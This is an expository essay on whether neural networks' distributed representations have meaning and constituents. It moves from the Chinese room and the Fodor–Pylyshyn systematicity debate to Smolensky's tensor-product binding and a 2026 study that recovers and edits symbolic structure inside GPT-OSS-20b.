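Searle uses the room to argue for the third premise. He adds that the person inside could decide to treat the characters as chess moves, while someone at the window took them for stock-market predictions. The rules would be the same in each case, so he concludes that the symbols have no meaning of their own.

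Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agree that the room does not understand Chinese, but object that the third premise already assumes most of the conclusion. They imagine a critic of the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic waves a magnet in a dark room, sees nothing, and concludes that electromagnetic forces are not enough to produce light. The magnet does produce waves, but it moves about 10¹⁵ times too slowly for anyone to see them. Similarly, we may fail to see any understanding in the room because we do not know what understanding consists of. Searle answers that the two cases differ because the theory of light describes physical causes, whereas formal symbols can only bring about the next step of the program.

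But a running program is also a physical process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a 1996 parody in which Chalmers argues that following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake, because recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly. Searle could reply that crumbliness depends on the flour and the heat, and that thought similarly depends on the brain's biochemistry. They would then disagree about whether thought depends on the brain's material or on its causal organisation, which a program can reproduce in other materials.

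### Whether the argument reaches networks

Chalmers gives a different reply, about the level at which a system computes. He first points out that Searle means internal content, the kind a brain would still have if kept alive in a vat. Connecting the computer to cameras and robot arms would therefore not satisfy Searle, even if it gave the computer other kinds of content.

Chalmers then argues that the third premise is false as it stands. The brain follows the laws of physics, and meaning plays no part in whether a neuron fires, yet the brain has contents. He suggests a narrower premise, that manipulating atomic tokens can never give meaning to those same tokens. This still counts against a LISP program, whose atoms are supposed to have meaning. It doesn't count against a subsymbolic network, because the rules there apply to units that aren't supposed to mean anything, and the contents belong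 to patterns across those units.

The example of the brain refutes Searle only if the brain's contents come from its organisation alone, which is the point in dispute. Chalmers takes the premise to be that a system consisting entirely of rule-following behaviour cannot have content. Searle claims only that following rules is not enough. He accepts that brains are computers in a trivial sense and that they think, but he attributes their thinking to specific biological processes.

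Searle extends the argument to networks by imagining a "Chinese gym" full of English speakers who do the work of a network's units and connections. None of them understands Chinese. Churchland and Churchland reply that no neuron understands English either, although a whole brain can. They add that a faithful simulation would take about 10¹⁴ people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths. The gym shows at most that the units have no understanding, which Chalmers already accepts.

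Searle's other point about networks is harder to answer. Any computation that many units perform at once can also be done one step at a time, so a single person could memorise the network's rules and work through them. The numbers would be as meaningless to this person as the Chinese characters. If the network's patterns have content anyway, that content must belong to something other than the person. Chalmers mentions a common reply of this kind, that Searle has confused two systems that share one location. But someone defending a LISP program could give the same reply, so it does not favour networks.

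### Meaning from relations between tokens

Chalmers considers several replies on behalf of symbolic AI, which he does not claim to have refuted. One is that complex expressions, such as (IS-A CLYDE ELEPHANT), have as much inner structure as a distributed pattern. He answers that this structure captures only how the parts combine and does not make the expression about elephants rather than apples.

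Chalmers thinks the most promising reply is that tokens may get their meaning from how they interact with one another. ELEPHANT might mean what it does because the program connects it with TRUNK, GREY and ANIMAL in the right ways. The meaning would then lie outside the token but inside the system, which may be all that internal content requires. Chalmers finds this coherent, but he suspects that the content would belong more to the pattern of interactions than to any single token. If so, Newell and Simon would have to give up the idea that atoms designate. That might not be a large change, because they already define designation by what an expression enables the system to do.

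Chalmers says that distributed representations in networks have content because of their internal structure. But nothing in the elephant's pattern, (1, 2), has to do with elephants on its own. The pattern reflects meaning only by comparison with others. It is closer to the patterns for horses, which are also large, and mice, which are also wild, than to the pattern for dogs, which are neither. A LISP program could record the same similarities as links between atoms, but a programmer would have to write rules that use the links. In a network, similar patterns automatically have similar effects.

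### Whether structure is enough

Chalmers describes distributed patterns as "much more plausible candidates to be meaningful" than atomic symbols. He also admits that it is a mystery how meaning could emerge from syntax, in brains as well as in computers. His caution seems right, because a pattern's inner structure alone does not determine what it means.

The animal network could sort drinks with all its numbers unchanged. Black coffee would have the elephant's pattern, hot sweet tea the horse's, lemonade the dog's and cold water the mouse's. The unit for "large" would indicate "hot", and the unit for "domestic" would indicate "sweetened". The structure rules out some interpretations, such as one that swaps elephants and mice but keeps everything else the same. So Searle goes too far when he says we could interpret the symbols in unlimited ways, at least if an interpretation has to make sense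 of what the system does. A larger structure would rule out more interpretations, but we would still need a reason to think that only one remained.

A network with random weights gives another reason for doubt. Its activation vectors can be as intricate as a trained network's, and each number in them has its own effect on the next layer, but we would have little reason to say that one of these vectors meant "elephant".

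The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wanted symbols to be active as well as to have inner structure. Chalmers quotes his view that formal tokens such as "hamburger" are "in themselves empty". Hofstadter thought they were empty because they are passive and a program has to move them around. He proposed "active symbols", which would emerge from many small computations and carry their own meaning, without a program manipulating them directly. His research group, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, builds models on the similar principle that thinking emerges from a great deal of parallel activity.

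Chalmers considers distributed patterns a step towards active symbols, since they too emerge from activity at a lower level. But he notes an objection by Kaplan, Weaver and French that these patterns are not yet fully active, because they do not function autonomously. In the animal network, for example, the elephant's pattern does nothing except determine the activity of the next two units.

### Two versions of the language of thought

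Jerry Fodor's language of thought hypothesis is the best-known theory of the mind as a symbolic system. Chalmers, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, divides it into two claims. The representational claim, which he traces to the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, is that thoughts are structured like sentences. A person can combine a representation of Biden with one of being president to judge that Biden is president, and can reuse the representation of Biden to judge that Biden is from Delaware. The computational claim, which Fodor added, is that these word-like representations are also the basic items that the mind computes with.

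Chalmers accepts the representational claim and rejects the computational one. A system could have meaningful parts that combine systematically and still compute with something finer. He thinks large language models arguably work this way. The word vectors serve as the separate parts of a sentence, but the network computes with the individual numbers in them, which often have no clear meaning. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that networks lack the structure needed to combine meaningful parts systematically.

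Defenders of symbolic theories often say that a network with structured representations merely implements a symbolic program. Chalmers thinks this would be true only if there were a symbolic algorithm with the same inputs and outputs as the network, and the network's own algorithm were a more detailed version of it. He thinks the success of deep learning is strong evidence that no such symbolic algorithm exists for the most interesting networks. Networks can also operate on a distributed pattern as a whole, without first separating it into words, and he suspects that operations like these explain much of what networks can do.

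But the evidence from deep learning is indirect. Programmers have not written a symbolic program that matches a large language model, but this might only mean that such a program would be too complicated for people to write. Whether a network computes with symbols may also depend on the task, since it could follow a symbolic procedure when it adds two numbers but not when it judges the tone of a letter.

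## How one pattern over many units can stand for one thing

In a localist network, each thing has its own unit. Neuroscientists call the extreme version a grandmother cell, a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that the idea began as a joke, and that the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron" does not fit it because the neuron also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

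In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) describe distributed representation, in which each thing is represented by a pattern over many shared units. They see it as one way of building symbolic structures in a network, with some useful side effects, rather than as a rival to symbolic theories. They think the patterns are distributed within separate modules, such as those for mental images and sentence structures, and not over the whole brain.

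### Coarse coding

Suppose a dot can be at any of ten positions on a line. A coarse code represents its position with units that each cover three neighbouring positions.

```
position  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10
unit A    #  #  #  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
unit B    .  #  #  #  .  .  .  .  .  .
unit C    .  .  #  #  #  .  .  .  .  .
unit D    .  .  .  #  #  #  .  .  .  .
unit E    .  .  .  .  #  #  #  .  .  .
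unit F    .  .  .  .  .  #  #  #  .  .
unit G    .  .  .  .  .  .  #  #  #  .
unit H    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #  #  #
```

If the dot is at 5, units C, D and E are active, and 5 is the only position that all three cover. Near the ends, identifying the position also depends on which units are inactive. When the dot is at 1, only A is active, and we can rule out 2 and 3 because B is inactive.

The units in this code have content of their own. Activity in C means that the dot is at 3, 4 or 5, so it would be wrong if the dot were at 9. This content is broad, and the pattern across the units narrows it down. Coarse coding therefore combines vague contents into a precise one, which is less puzzling than getting meaning from units that have none.

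Hinton and colleagues measure the accuracy of a code by counting how often the set of active units changes as a dot moves across the space in a straight line. If the space is itself a line, the dot enters and leaves every zone, however wide the zones are, so widening them brings no gain. In a plane, the dot misses many of the zones, but it passes through more of them if they are larger. For n units whose zones have radius r, in a space of k dimensions, accuracy is proportional to

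n × rᵏ⁻¹.

For example, it takes six numbers to describe the position and direction of a certain kind of edge in three-dimensional space. Doubling the radius of the zones makes the code for such edges 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate. If the zones did not overlap, doubling the accuracy would take 2⁶ = 64 times as many units.

This advantage disappears in crowded scenes. In the ten-position code, dots at 4 and 6 activate units B to F. A third dot at 5 would activate no further units, so the network could not detect it. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues suggest making the zones about as wide as the gaps between features. Neighbouring positions share most of their units, so they tend to have similar effects on later layers. That suits a task such as pointing at the dot better than one that requires an unrelated response to each position.

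### Microfeatures and sets of words

The same method works for items that do not lie in a space. Each unit stands for a set of items, and the pattern picks out the item that belongs to all the active sets. Hinton and colleagues say that each active unit represents a "microfeature" of the item, and they treat the connections as weak rules for inferring one microfeature from another. To recall an intelligent actor who was also a politician, for example, the network starts with the units for those properties, and its connections fill in the rest of the pattern. The network can recreate an inactive pattern from the strengths of its connections, each of which also helps to store many other patterns, so the pattern needs no storage place of its own.

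Spelling and meaning seem to be a hard case for this approach, because similar spellings rarely have similar meanings. Suppose that each unit in a middle layer responds to a set of words and supports every element of meaning that occurs in any of them. An element becomes active only if all the active middle units support it. The probability that a wrong element becomes active is

(1 − (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹)ᵘ,

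where p is the proportion of words with that element, w is the number of words in each set, and u is the number of active middle units. With p = 0.01, w = 11 and u = 10, the probability is about 6 in 100 billion. Even with 101 words in each set, it is only about 1%. The units can respond to many words each because a wrong element has to get support from all of them by chance.

Hinton and colleagues also trained a network with 20 middle units to link 20 strings of letters with randomly chosen meanings, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. The network had enough middle units to give each word its own, but it used many for each word. Removing one middle unit typically made several words slightly less reliable without wiping out any single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word. The researchers compare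 this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, in which a person might read PEACH as "apricot".

In another test, they added noise to the connections, which reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network on most of the words. Its performance also improved on the words they left out, although the random pairings gave those words no relation to the others. All the words depended on the same connections, so retraining on some words helped the rest. A network with a separate unit for each word would not have improved on the words left out.

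These experiments are good evidence that the network spread each word over many units, but they do not show whether the individual units had contents. A middle unit might have responded to words with something in common, or to an arbitrary set of words.

### Generalisation and interference

If you learn that chimpanzees like onions, you will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. Hinton and colleagues use this example to explain how overlapping patterns produce generalisation. Suppose two units are active for every ape, and each species also has one unit of its own. A later unit estimates whether an ape likes onions by taking a weighted sum of these activities, with weights that start at zero. Training it to give 1 for chimpanzees raises the weights from the three chimpanzee units to 1/3 each. Gorillas share two of those units, so the estimate for gorillas rises to 2/3.

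If the network then learns that gibbons dislike onions, training lowers their estimate from 2/3 to 0 by reducing the weight from each of their three active units by 2/9. But two of those units are also active for chimpanzees, so the estimate for chimpanzees falls from 1 to 5/9. This unwanted effect is called interference, and it has the same cause as the helpful guess about gorillas.

Training on both facts repeatedly solves the problem by giving more weight to the unit that only chimpanzees activate. If the network also learns that orangutans dislike onions, and training continues until it gets all three species right, the estimate for gorillas settles at 2/7, which is lower than before but still above zero. We would expect the same from a person who concluded that liking onions was mostly peculiar to chimpanzees.

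A training step on one pattern affects another in proportion to their dot product, which we calculate by multiplying each number in one pattern by the matching number in the other and adding up the results. Patterns with a dot product of zero are orthogonal, and training on one has no effect on the other. A network that used only orthogonal patterns would therefore avoid interference, but training it on other patterns would not change its estimate for gorillas.

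### Colour and size in two units

In coarse coding, we can describe what each unit covers. Other codes mix properties in a way that makes the units harder to describe, as the animal network did with size and domestication. Let c be an object's colour, from −1 for blue to 1 for red, and let s be its size, from −1 for small to 1 for large. Two units store

u₁ = (c + s)/√2 and u₂ = (c − s)/√2.

An object with c = 0.8 and s = 0.2 gives the activities 0.71 and 0.42. An object with c = 0.2 and s = 0.8 gives 0.71 and −0.42. Unit 1 cannot distinguish the strongly red object from the much larger one, and neither unit represents colour or size by itself. Yet weighted sums of the two recover both properties exactly:

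c = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and s = (u₁ − u₂)/√2.

If we plot the units as the axes of a graph, colour and size lie along its diagonals. A later unit can use u₁ and u₂ as easily as the original values. It can compute the sum ac + bs by giving u₁ the weight (a + b)/√2 and u₂ the weight (a − b)/√2.

A group of units can carry a property exactly even if no single unit does. Each unit still has a meaning of its own. Unit 1, for example, carries the sum of colour and size, which is a definite quantity even though we have no word for it. To say that the code represents colour and size rather than mixtures of the two, we need a reason from outside the code, such as evidence that later parts of the system respond to the two properties separately.

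Recovering a property from a network's activity does not show that the network uses it. Olah (2023), in an informal note also called *Distributed Representations*, discusses a code with a separate neuron for each combination of colour and shape. Adding up the activity of the neurons for all the red shapes would tell us whether an object was red, but Olah does not think this code has a feature for red. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to change the network's activity and observe the effects.

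Olah says codes like our two-unit example are "distributed" only in a trivial sense, because changing the axes leaves the distances and angles between patterns the same. The example also has only two features for its two units, so it does not use superposition, the encoding of more features than there are units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) points out that every neuron can help represent every input even when a code has no more features than dimensions.

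The choice of axes does matter if the network processes each unit separately. Many layers set negative activities to zero, which would change the larger object's code from (0.71, −0.42) to (0.71, 0). The weighted sums would then give 0.5 for both colour and size, instead of 0.2 for colour and 0.8 for size.

### Van Gelder's definition

Codes described as "distributed" can have quite different strengths. With four colours and four shapes, eight neurons can represent all 16 combinations if each colour and each shape has its own neuron. Four on-off neurons are enough if each combination has its own arbitrary pattern. But Olah notes that a weighted sum of those four neurons cannot pick out most colours or shapes, so what a network learns about one green shape need not carry over to another.

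The philosopher Tim van Gelder looked for a definition of distributed representation that would cover the main cases. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, he thought it too weak to require only that each item extend over many units. That property helps networks survive damage, but ordinary mental images have it too. On his stronger definition, a representation is distributed if it uses the same resources to represent different items. His dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), adds that a single state then represents many contents at once. He calls this "superposition", but does not require more features than units.

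Strong distribution in this sense comes in degrees. The colour-and-size code has it fully because both units carry both properties. The ten-position code has it only in part because positions 3 and 5 share one active unit, but positions 3 and 8 share none.

Van Gelder argues that distributed representation is incompatible with both the symbolic and the pictorial kind. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which any subset of a vector's numbers represents the same thing as the whole vector, only less precisely. Suppose each item has a random vector of 10,000 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and a system identifies an item by taking the dot product of its vector with every vector in memory. If half the numbers go missing, the right item still scores 5,000, while a wrong one usually scores within 150 of zero.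 Half of the vector therefore still represents the whole item, whereas half of a photograph shows only half of the scene. The vector's parts have content, but they don't satisfy the Parts Principle, which requires them to represent parts of the item.

The contrast with symbols is less clear. LibreTexts objects that traditional semantic networks, which count as symbolic, also define concepts as sets of features and reuse features across concepts. Van Gelder later suggested, in *Distributed vs. local representation*, that what makes a representation distributed may not be how items correspond to resources.

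### Duede's dilemma

Duede (2023) argues in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that distribution gives us no reason to think a network's inner parts represent the world in detail. Duede discusses networks that scientists use as models, such as one that predicts the formation enthalpy of materials, a measure of the energy involved in forming them. Its developers concluded from its inner activity that it had learned some chemistry. In a fine-grained scientific model, we can say what most of the parts mean in terms of the target, the thing being modeled. For example, the variables in a simple regression usually stand for measured properties.

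Duede accepts that a network's inputs and outputs represent its target, and considers it trivial that the network's inner states are representations in the functional sense used in neuroscience, which concerns what a state does for the system. The dispute is over whether the inner states also stand for particular aspects of the target.

Someone might say that they do, but that we have trouble finding the contents because they are distributed. Duede's answer is a dilemma:

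- Perhaps each unit stands for a set of items, and the pattern picks out their overlap, as Hinton and colleagues proposed. But this assumes that the units have contents, which is what we wanted to establish. It does not help to say that the contents are microfeatures too complex for people to understand, because we would need evidence for those too.
- Perhaps every unit serves every content. Then there is nowhere to look for the meaning of a particular unit. Adding one training example, or simply training the network again, would change what each unit contributes, so any meaning we assigned to it would be arbitrary.

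The colour-and-size code is a counterexample to the claim that we cannot assign meanings when every unit serves every content. Both units serve both properties, but we can assign colour to one weighted sum of the units and size to another. This can still be possible after retraining. If a new network used u₁ = 0.6c + 0.8s and u₂ = 0.8c − 0.6s, each unit would carry a different mixture, but 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂ would still equal c. Duede is right that the role of a single unit may be an accident of training, but this does not make the content of the whole pattern accidental.

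However, we only know that our two units carry colour and size because we designed them to. Assuming that a trained network must contain similar weighted sums would be the same mistake as assuming that its units have contents. The example shows that a search for distributed contents could succeed, but Duede can still ask for evidence that it has succeeded in a given network.

Even with such evidence, the network might not be a useful scientific representation. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval (2026) argues that experiments on a network's inner activity can show that it uses information about a property of the target. But these experiments mainly explain the network, and scientists have no agreed rules for reasoning from its parts to the target. Kieval regards the network itself as the user of its learned representations, and thinks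 scientists can get closer to scientific representation by building theoretical knowledge of the target into the network's design. Duede concludes that networks are highly idealised models that represent their targets without matching them part by part. Neither argument rules out contents that matter to the network's own processing.

### Meaning from the surrounding net

Duede treats a unit's changing contribution as a reason to doubt that the unit has a definite meaning. Von der Malsburg compared neurons to pixels seen through a hole in a sheet of paper. He thinks that the other neurons active with a neuron can give it a specific meaning on each occasion.

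In von der Malsburg's theory, a neuron stays active only if it receives support from perhaps a few dozen other active neurons. A cortical neuron has about 10,000 incoming connections. If only one neuron in 10,000 is active at a time, random wiring would give each neuron an average of one active connection, so learning has to build groups whose members support one another. An arriving signal first activates far too many neurons, and a wave of inhibition then silences those without enough support. Since a neuron needs only a small fraction of its connections at any moment, it can belong to several groups, and its meaning depends on which group is active.

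Von der Malsburg illustrates the idea with a picture in which a sitting person also forms the nose of a large face. Someone who recognises the face sees the person as a nose. A system that identified each detail before processing the whole might identify only the person and miss the face.

We can understand the influence of context in a weaker way. In the ten-position code, unit C helps to represent position 3 when A and B are active, and position 5 when D and E are active. But we can say that C means "3, 4 or 5" both times and that the other units narrow this to one position. The same goes for a pixel and its colour.

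The picture of the face supports a stronger claim, because in von der Malsburg's theory the whole affects which neurons stay active. Even so, a neuron that responds to a curved edge may do so in both the person and the nose. That would be a reason to say that the neuron has a thin content of its own and the surrounding net adds the more specific meaning.

A code whose individual units carry no information about what the whole represents would have to be quite unusual. Suppose that unit 1 switches on or off at random, and that unit 2 matches it when a face is present and differs from it otherwise. Comparing the two units shows whether a face is present, but either one alone gives no information about it. No single weighted sum of the units can decode this, and little would lead a network to learn it.

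## Whether a whole pattern can contain meaningful constituents

Each pattern described so far stands for one thing, such as an elephant or a position on a line. The thought that Mary loves John involves two people and a relation, and it matters who loves whom. In the sentence "Mary loves John", each word is a constituent, a meaningful part that can also occur in other sentences. If a network represents the whole thought with a single activation vector, it is not obvious that anything in the vector corresponds to Mary.

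In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized connectionism, which models the mind as a neural network. They argued that a pattern of activity across such a network has no meaningful constituents.

### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn begin by observing that certain abilities occur together. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They call this property systematicity, and contrast it with learning a language from a phrase book. Someone who had memorised phrases might say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect animals to be systematic too. It would be strange if we could teach an animal to choose a picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but never one in which the triangle is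 larger.

Their explanation is that the two thoughts about John and the girl have the same parts in a different arrangement. The parts must also keep roughly the same meaning from one thought to the next, which is the principle of compositionality. Idioms are the exception, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean does not help anyone understand "kicked the bucket".

Fodor and Pylyshyn then compare two simple machines. A symbolic machine has the expression "A&B" on its tape and writes "P" whenever it finds an expression of the form "P&Q". The symbol for A is physically part of the symbol for A&B. In a network, one node might stand for A&B and switch on another node that stands for A, but neither node is part of the other. An engineer could connect the nodes so that the network infers "John went to the store" from sentences about two or four people, but not from sentences about three.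 Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can be systematic, but they object that nothing about networks explains why minds always are.

Spreading each node over many units does not give it meaningful constituents, because the units need not mean anything. Microfeatures do not provide constituents either. The pattern for a cup may include a unit for "has a handle", but that unit stands for a property of cups, whereas the word "Mary" is a constituent of the sentence "John loves Mary" rather than a property of it.

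A network could instead represent that John loves Mary with features such as "John-as-subject" and "Mary-as-object". If it also had to represent that Bill hates Sally, the features would no longer show who loves whom. More specific features would solve the problem, but Fodor and Pylyshyn estimate that the network would need about as many features as the language has sentences. "Mary-as-subject" and "Mary-as-object" would also be unrelated features, despite their labels, so the network could have one without the other.

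Fodor and Pylyshyn allow connectionists one option, which is to build a symbol system out of a network. The network would then count as the machinery on which the mind runs, and psychology would still be about symbols. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) write in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that critics mostly replied either that specialised networks could be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn thought or that people are less systematic.

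### Coffee with and without a cup

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued that activation patterns have constituents, but that these change with context. In his best-known example, he subtracts the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee to get a representation of coffee. If the units stand for microfeatures, the subtraction might leave "hot liquid", "burnt smell" and "brown liquid touching porcelain".

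If we do the same with a can of coffee, we might get "dry granules" and "burnt smell", while a coffee tree might give "red berries". Fodor and Pylyshyn report that Smolensky accepted this result and did not expect connectionist representations to be independent of context. The various representations of coffee would have only a family resemblance.

Fodor and Pylyshyn object that reasoning requires a term to keep the same meaning, and that a similar meaning is not enough. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, we can infer that turtles are slower than Ferraris because "slower than" means the same thing each time. "Furrier than" resembles "slower than" in being transitive, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, we cannot conclude anything about how the speeds of turtles and Ferraris compare.

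They also suspect that many apparent effects of context are ordinary ambiguity. "Chicken" can mean an animal or a meat, and the words "feed the" select the first meaning. If those words created the animal meaning, we could also say "feed the veal". "Coffee" may similarly have separate meanings for a drink, a powder and a plant.

The subtraction also assigns "brown liquid touching porcelain" to the coffee, which is arbitrary because this feature depends on both the coffee and the cup. The example shows that part of a pattern can depend on coffee, but it does not give us a part we could move into another thought.

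### Binding words to roles

Smolensky's second proposal keeps the constituents fixed. Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), describes a way for a network to record which item fills which position. The items, such as words, are called fillers, and the positions, such as the agent who does the loving, are called roles. Fillers and roles each have a vector, and the pattern for the whole structure is

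f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ, or Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ.

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other.

Suppose that Mary has the vector (1, 2), "loves" has (1, −1) and John has (2, 1). If we just added these, "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary" would both be (4, 2). To tell them apart, we also need role vectors, such as (1, 2, 2) for the agent, (2, 1, −2) for the verb and (2, −2, 1) for the patient (the person loved). Each word vector has two numbers and each role vector has three, so the pattern takes 2 × 3 = 6 units.

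```
unit                 1    2    3    4    5    6
Mary ⊗ agent         1    2    2    2    4    4
loves ⊗ verb         2    1   -2   -2   -1    2
John ⊗ patient       4   -4    2    2   -2    1
whole pattern        7   -1    2    2    1    7
```

No unit belongs to a single word or role. The first unit's activity of 7, for example, is the sum of 1 from Mary, 2 from "loves" and 4 from John. Smolensky had emphasised in an earlier conference paper, *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, that both roles and fillers can be spread over any number of units.

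To find out who the agent is, we take the dot product of the agent's role vector with the first three units, and then with the last three. We divide each result by 9, the dot product of the role vector with itself:

(7×1 − 1×2 + 2×2) / 9 = 1

(2×1 + 1×2 + 7×2) / 9 = 2.

This gives (1, 2), the vector for Mary. The other two words cancel out because the role vectors are orthogonal. The pattern for "John loves Mary" is (6, 3, 3, 3, −3, 6), and the same calculation gives (2, 1), the vector for John. A later unit in a network could compute either number in the vector as a weighted sum.

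Mary contributes (1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4) as the agent and (2, −2, 1, 4, −4, 2) as the patient. In both, the last three numbers are twice the first three. In John's contributions, the last three are half the first three. Fodor and Pylyshyn's features "Mary-as-subject" and "Mary-as-object" share no such pattern.

In the example about Bill and Sally, if the only roles were agent, verb and patient, adding two clauses together would again leave it unclear who loves whom. The network therefore needs roles such as "agent of the first clause". It can build these as tensor products of simpler roles, so it doesn't need a new feature for every sentence, but each level of nesting multiplies the number of units.

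### Whether the constituents are really there

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, reply that these are not constituents in the sense that matters. Writing the sentence "Mary loves John" requires writing the word "Mary". But when the six units hold the pattern (7, −1, 2, 2, 1, 7), Mary's contribution of (1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4) does not occur anywhere in the network. They argue that something absent cannot cause anything, so it cannot explain how the system thinks. If Smolensky replied that the parts are present as words are, he would be describing a symbol system built from a network.

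Fodor and Pylyshyn also want systematicity to follow from the theory as a matter of natural law. Hadley, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, notes that if they are right about this, probably no existing connectionist system meets the challenge. The demand may be too strong for symbolic theories as well, since a programmer could easily write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore have to assume that the mind's rules apply to every name alike.

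Tim van Gelder thinks participants in the dispute conflate two ways of combining parts. In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, he distinguishes the compositionality of symbolic systems from one found in connectionist models. In the symbolic or "concatenative" style, the system joins the parts end to end, and the whole contains them unchanged. The "functional" style requires only a reliable general procedure for making the whole from its parts and for getting them back.

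Gödel numbering, a technique from logic, is functional in this sense. Let "Mary" be 3, "loves" be 1 and "John" be 2, and let the first three prime numbers mark the three positions. "Mary loves John" is then 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600. None of the digits in 600 stands for a word, but we can recover the first word by counting how many times 600 can be divided evenly by 2. Tensor products work similarly, with dot products in place of division.

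A computer that stored sentences as Gödel numbers might have to extract the words before it could reason about them, so the words would have no effect while it was using the whole number. With tensor products, a later unit that takes a weighted sum of the whole pattern gets the same result as if it had processed the three contributions separately and added the results. The unit that computes the first number for the agent gets 1 from Mary and 0 from each of the other words. If we replaced Mary with someone else, its activity would change accordingly. Mary's contribution therefore affects later processing, although no separate set of units holds it.

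A better objection is that we can divide the same pattern in other ways. Units 1 and 4 hold (7, 2), units 2 and 5 hold (−1, 1), and units 3 and 6 hold (2, 7). We could call these pairs the fillers of three other roles, and they would add up to the whole pattern just as well. So arithmetic does not favor any one division. The reason to prefer Mary, "loves" and John is that their vectors recur. We recover (1, 2) from any sentence in which Mary is the agent, but units 1 and 4 hold (7, 2) in this sentence and other numbers in most others. This is close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement that parts recur with the same meaning. However, this reason applies only if the network uses the same vectors across many sentences.

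In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) still objected that Smolensky's vectors only encode the tree structures of symbolic theories, and that a merely encoded structure cannot explain why thoughts are compositional. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* holds that Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument fails, but that their conclusion survives the counterexamples of Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers.

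### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

Smolensky designed his tensor products by hand, so they showed only what a network could do. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for the same structure in networks that nobody had designed to have it. Smolensky is one of the researchers. Their method, DISCOVER, tries to reproduce a network's vectors with the formula

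W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

W and b stretch, rotate and shift the pattern, so the individual numbers may look meaningless even when the structure is intact. The researchers choose the fillers and roles in advance. They then fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the formula's output matches the network's own vectors as closely as possible. They then replace those vectors with the formula's output and check whether the network still gives the right answers.

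They first trained small networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters, using four kinds of network and ten copies of each for every task. The formula worked well when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list. On average, the networks still produced the whole list correctly more than 99% of the time in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 97.3% of the time in the twelfth.

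The formula failed when the roles were wrong, which suggests that it was not flexible enough to fit anything. In one kind of network trained to reverse lists, counting positions only from the left gave a poor approximation. Describing each letter by its two neighbours allowed 729 roles, but in every case it did worse than counting from both ends, which allowed only 21. Giving every letter the same role also failed, except in networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order does not matter.

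McCoy and colleagues then tested a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, on six kinds of problem: arithmetic, syllogisms, short computer programs, and three ways of rewriting English sentences, such as turning them into the passive. In every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the varying parts of each problem with vectors computed from the formula. The most successful version of the formula treated each word's vector as also holding information about all the earlier words, with roles such as "adjective describing the object". With this version, the model's accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points on any task.

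The researchers give the formula the words directly and assign their roles using parsing rules they wrote. The results are therefore evidence about how the model stores a sentence's structure, but not about how it works that structure out. A good fit also does not prove that the network makes every distinction in the formula. Several other methods of binding fillers to roles are special cases of the same formula, so we cannot tell from the experiments which of them a network uses.

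### Editing one constituent

If the vectors have constituents, changing one should be possible without changing the others. McCoy and colleagues change the last letter of the list Q, M, Z to U by subtracting the formula's vector for "Z in third place" from the network's vector and adding the formula's vector for "U in third place". This edit changes every number in the network's vector, so it does not require finding a unit for the letter Z.

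Across 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS, the model responded as intended 90.3% of the time on average. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should have changed the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time.

The researchers could also change a word's role. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. The model then behaved as though its input were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". This worked 98.0% of the time for adjectives and 95.8% of the time for whole relative clauses.

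Editing the vectors at a word's own position was usually almost enough to replace that word. Edits that moved a word to a new role were much less successful unless the researchers also changed the vectors for other words. So GPT-OSS seems to represent a word's identity fairly locally and to spread the sentence's structure across more positions.

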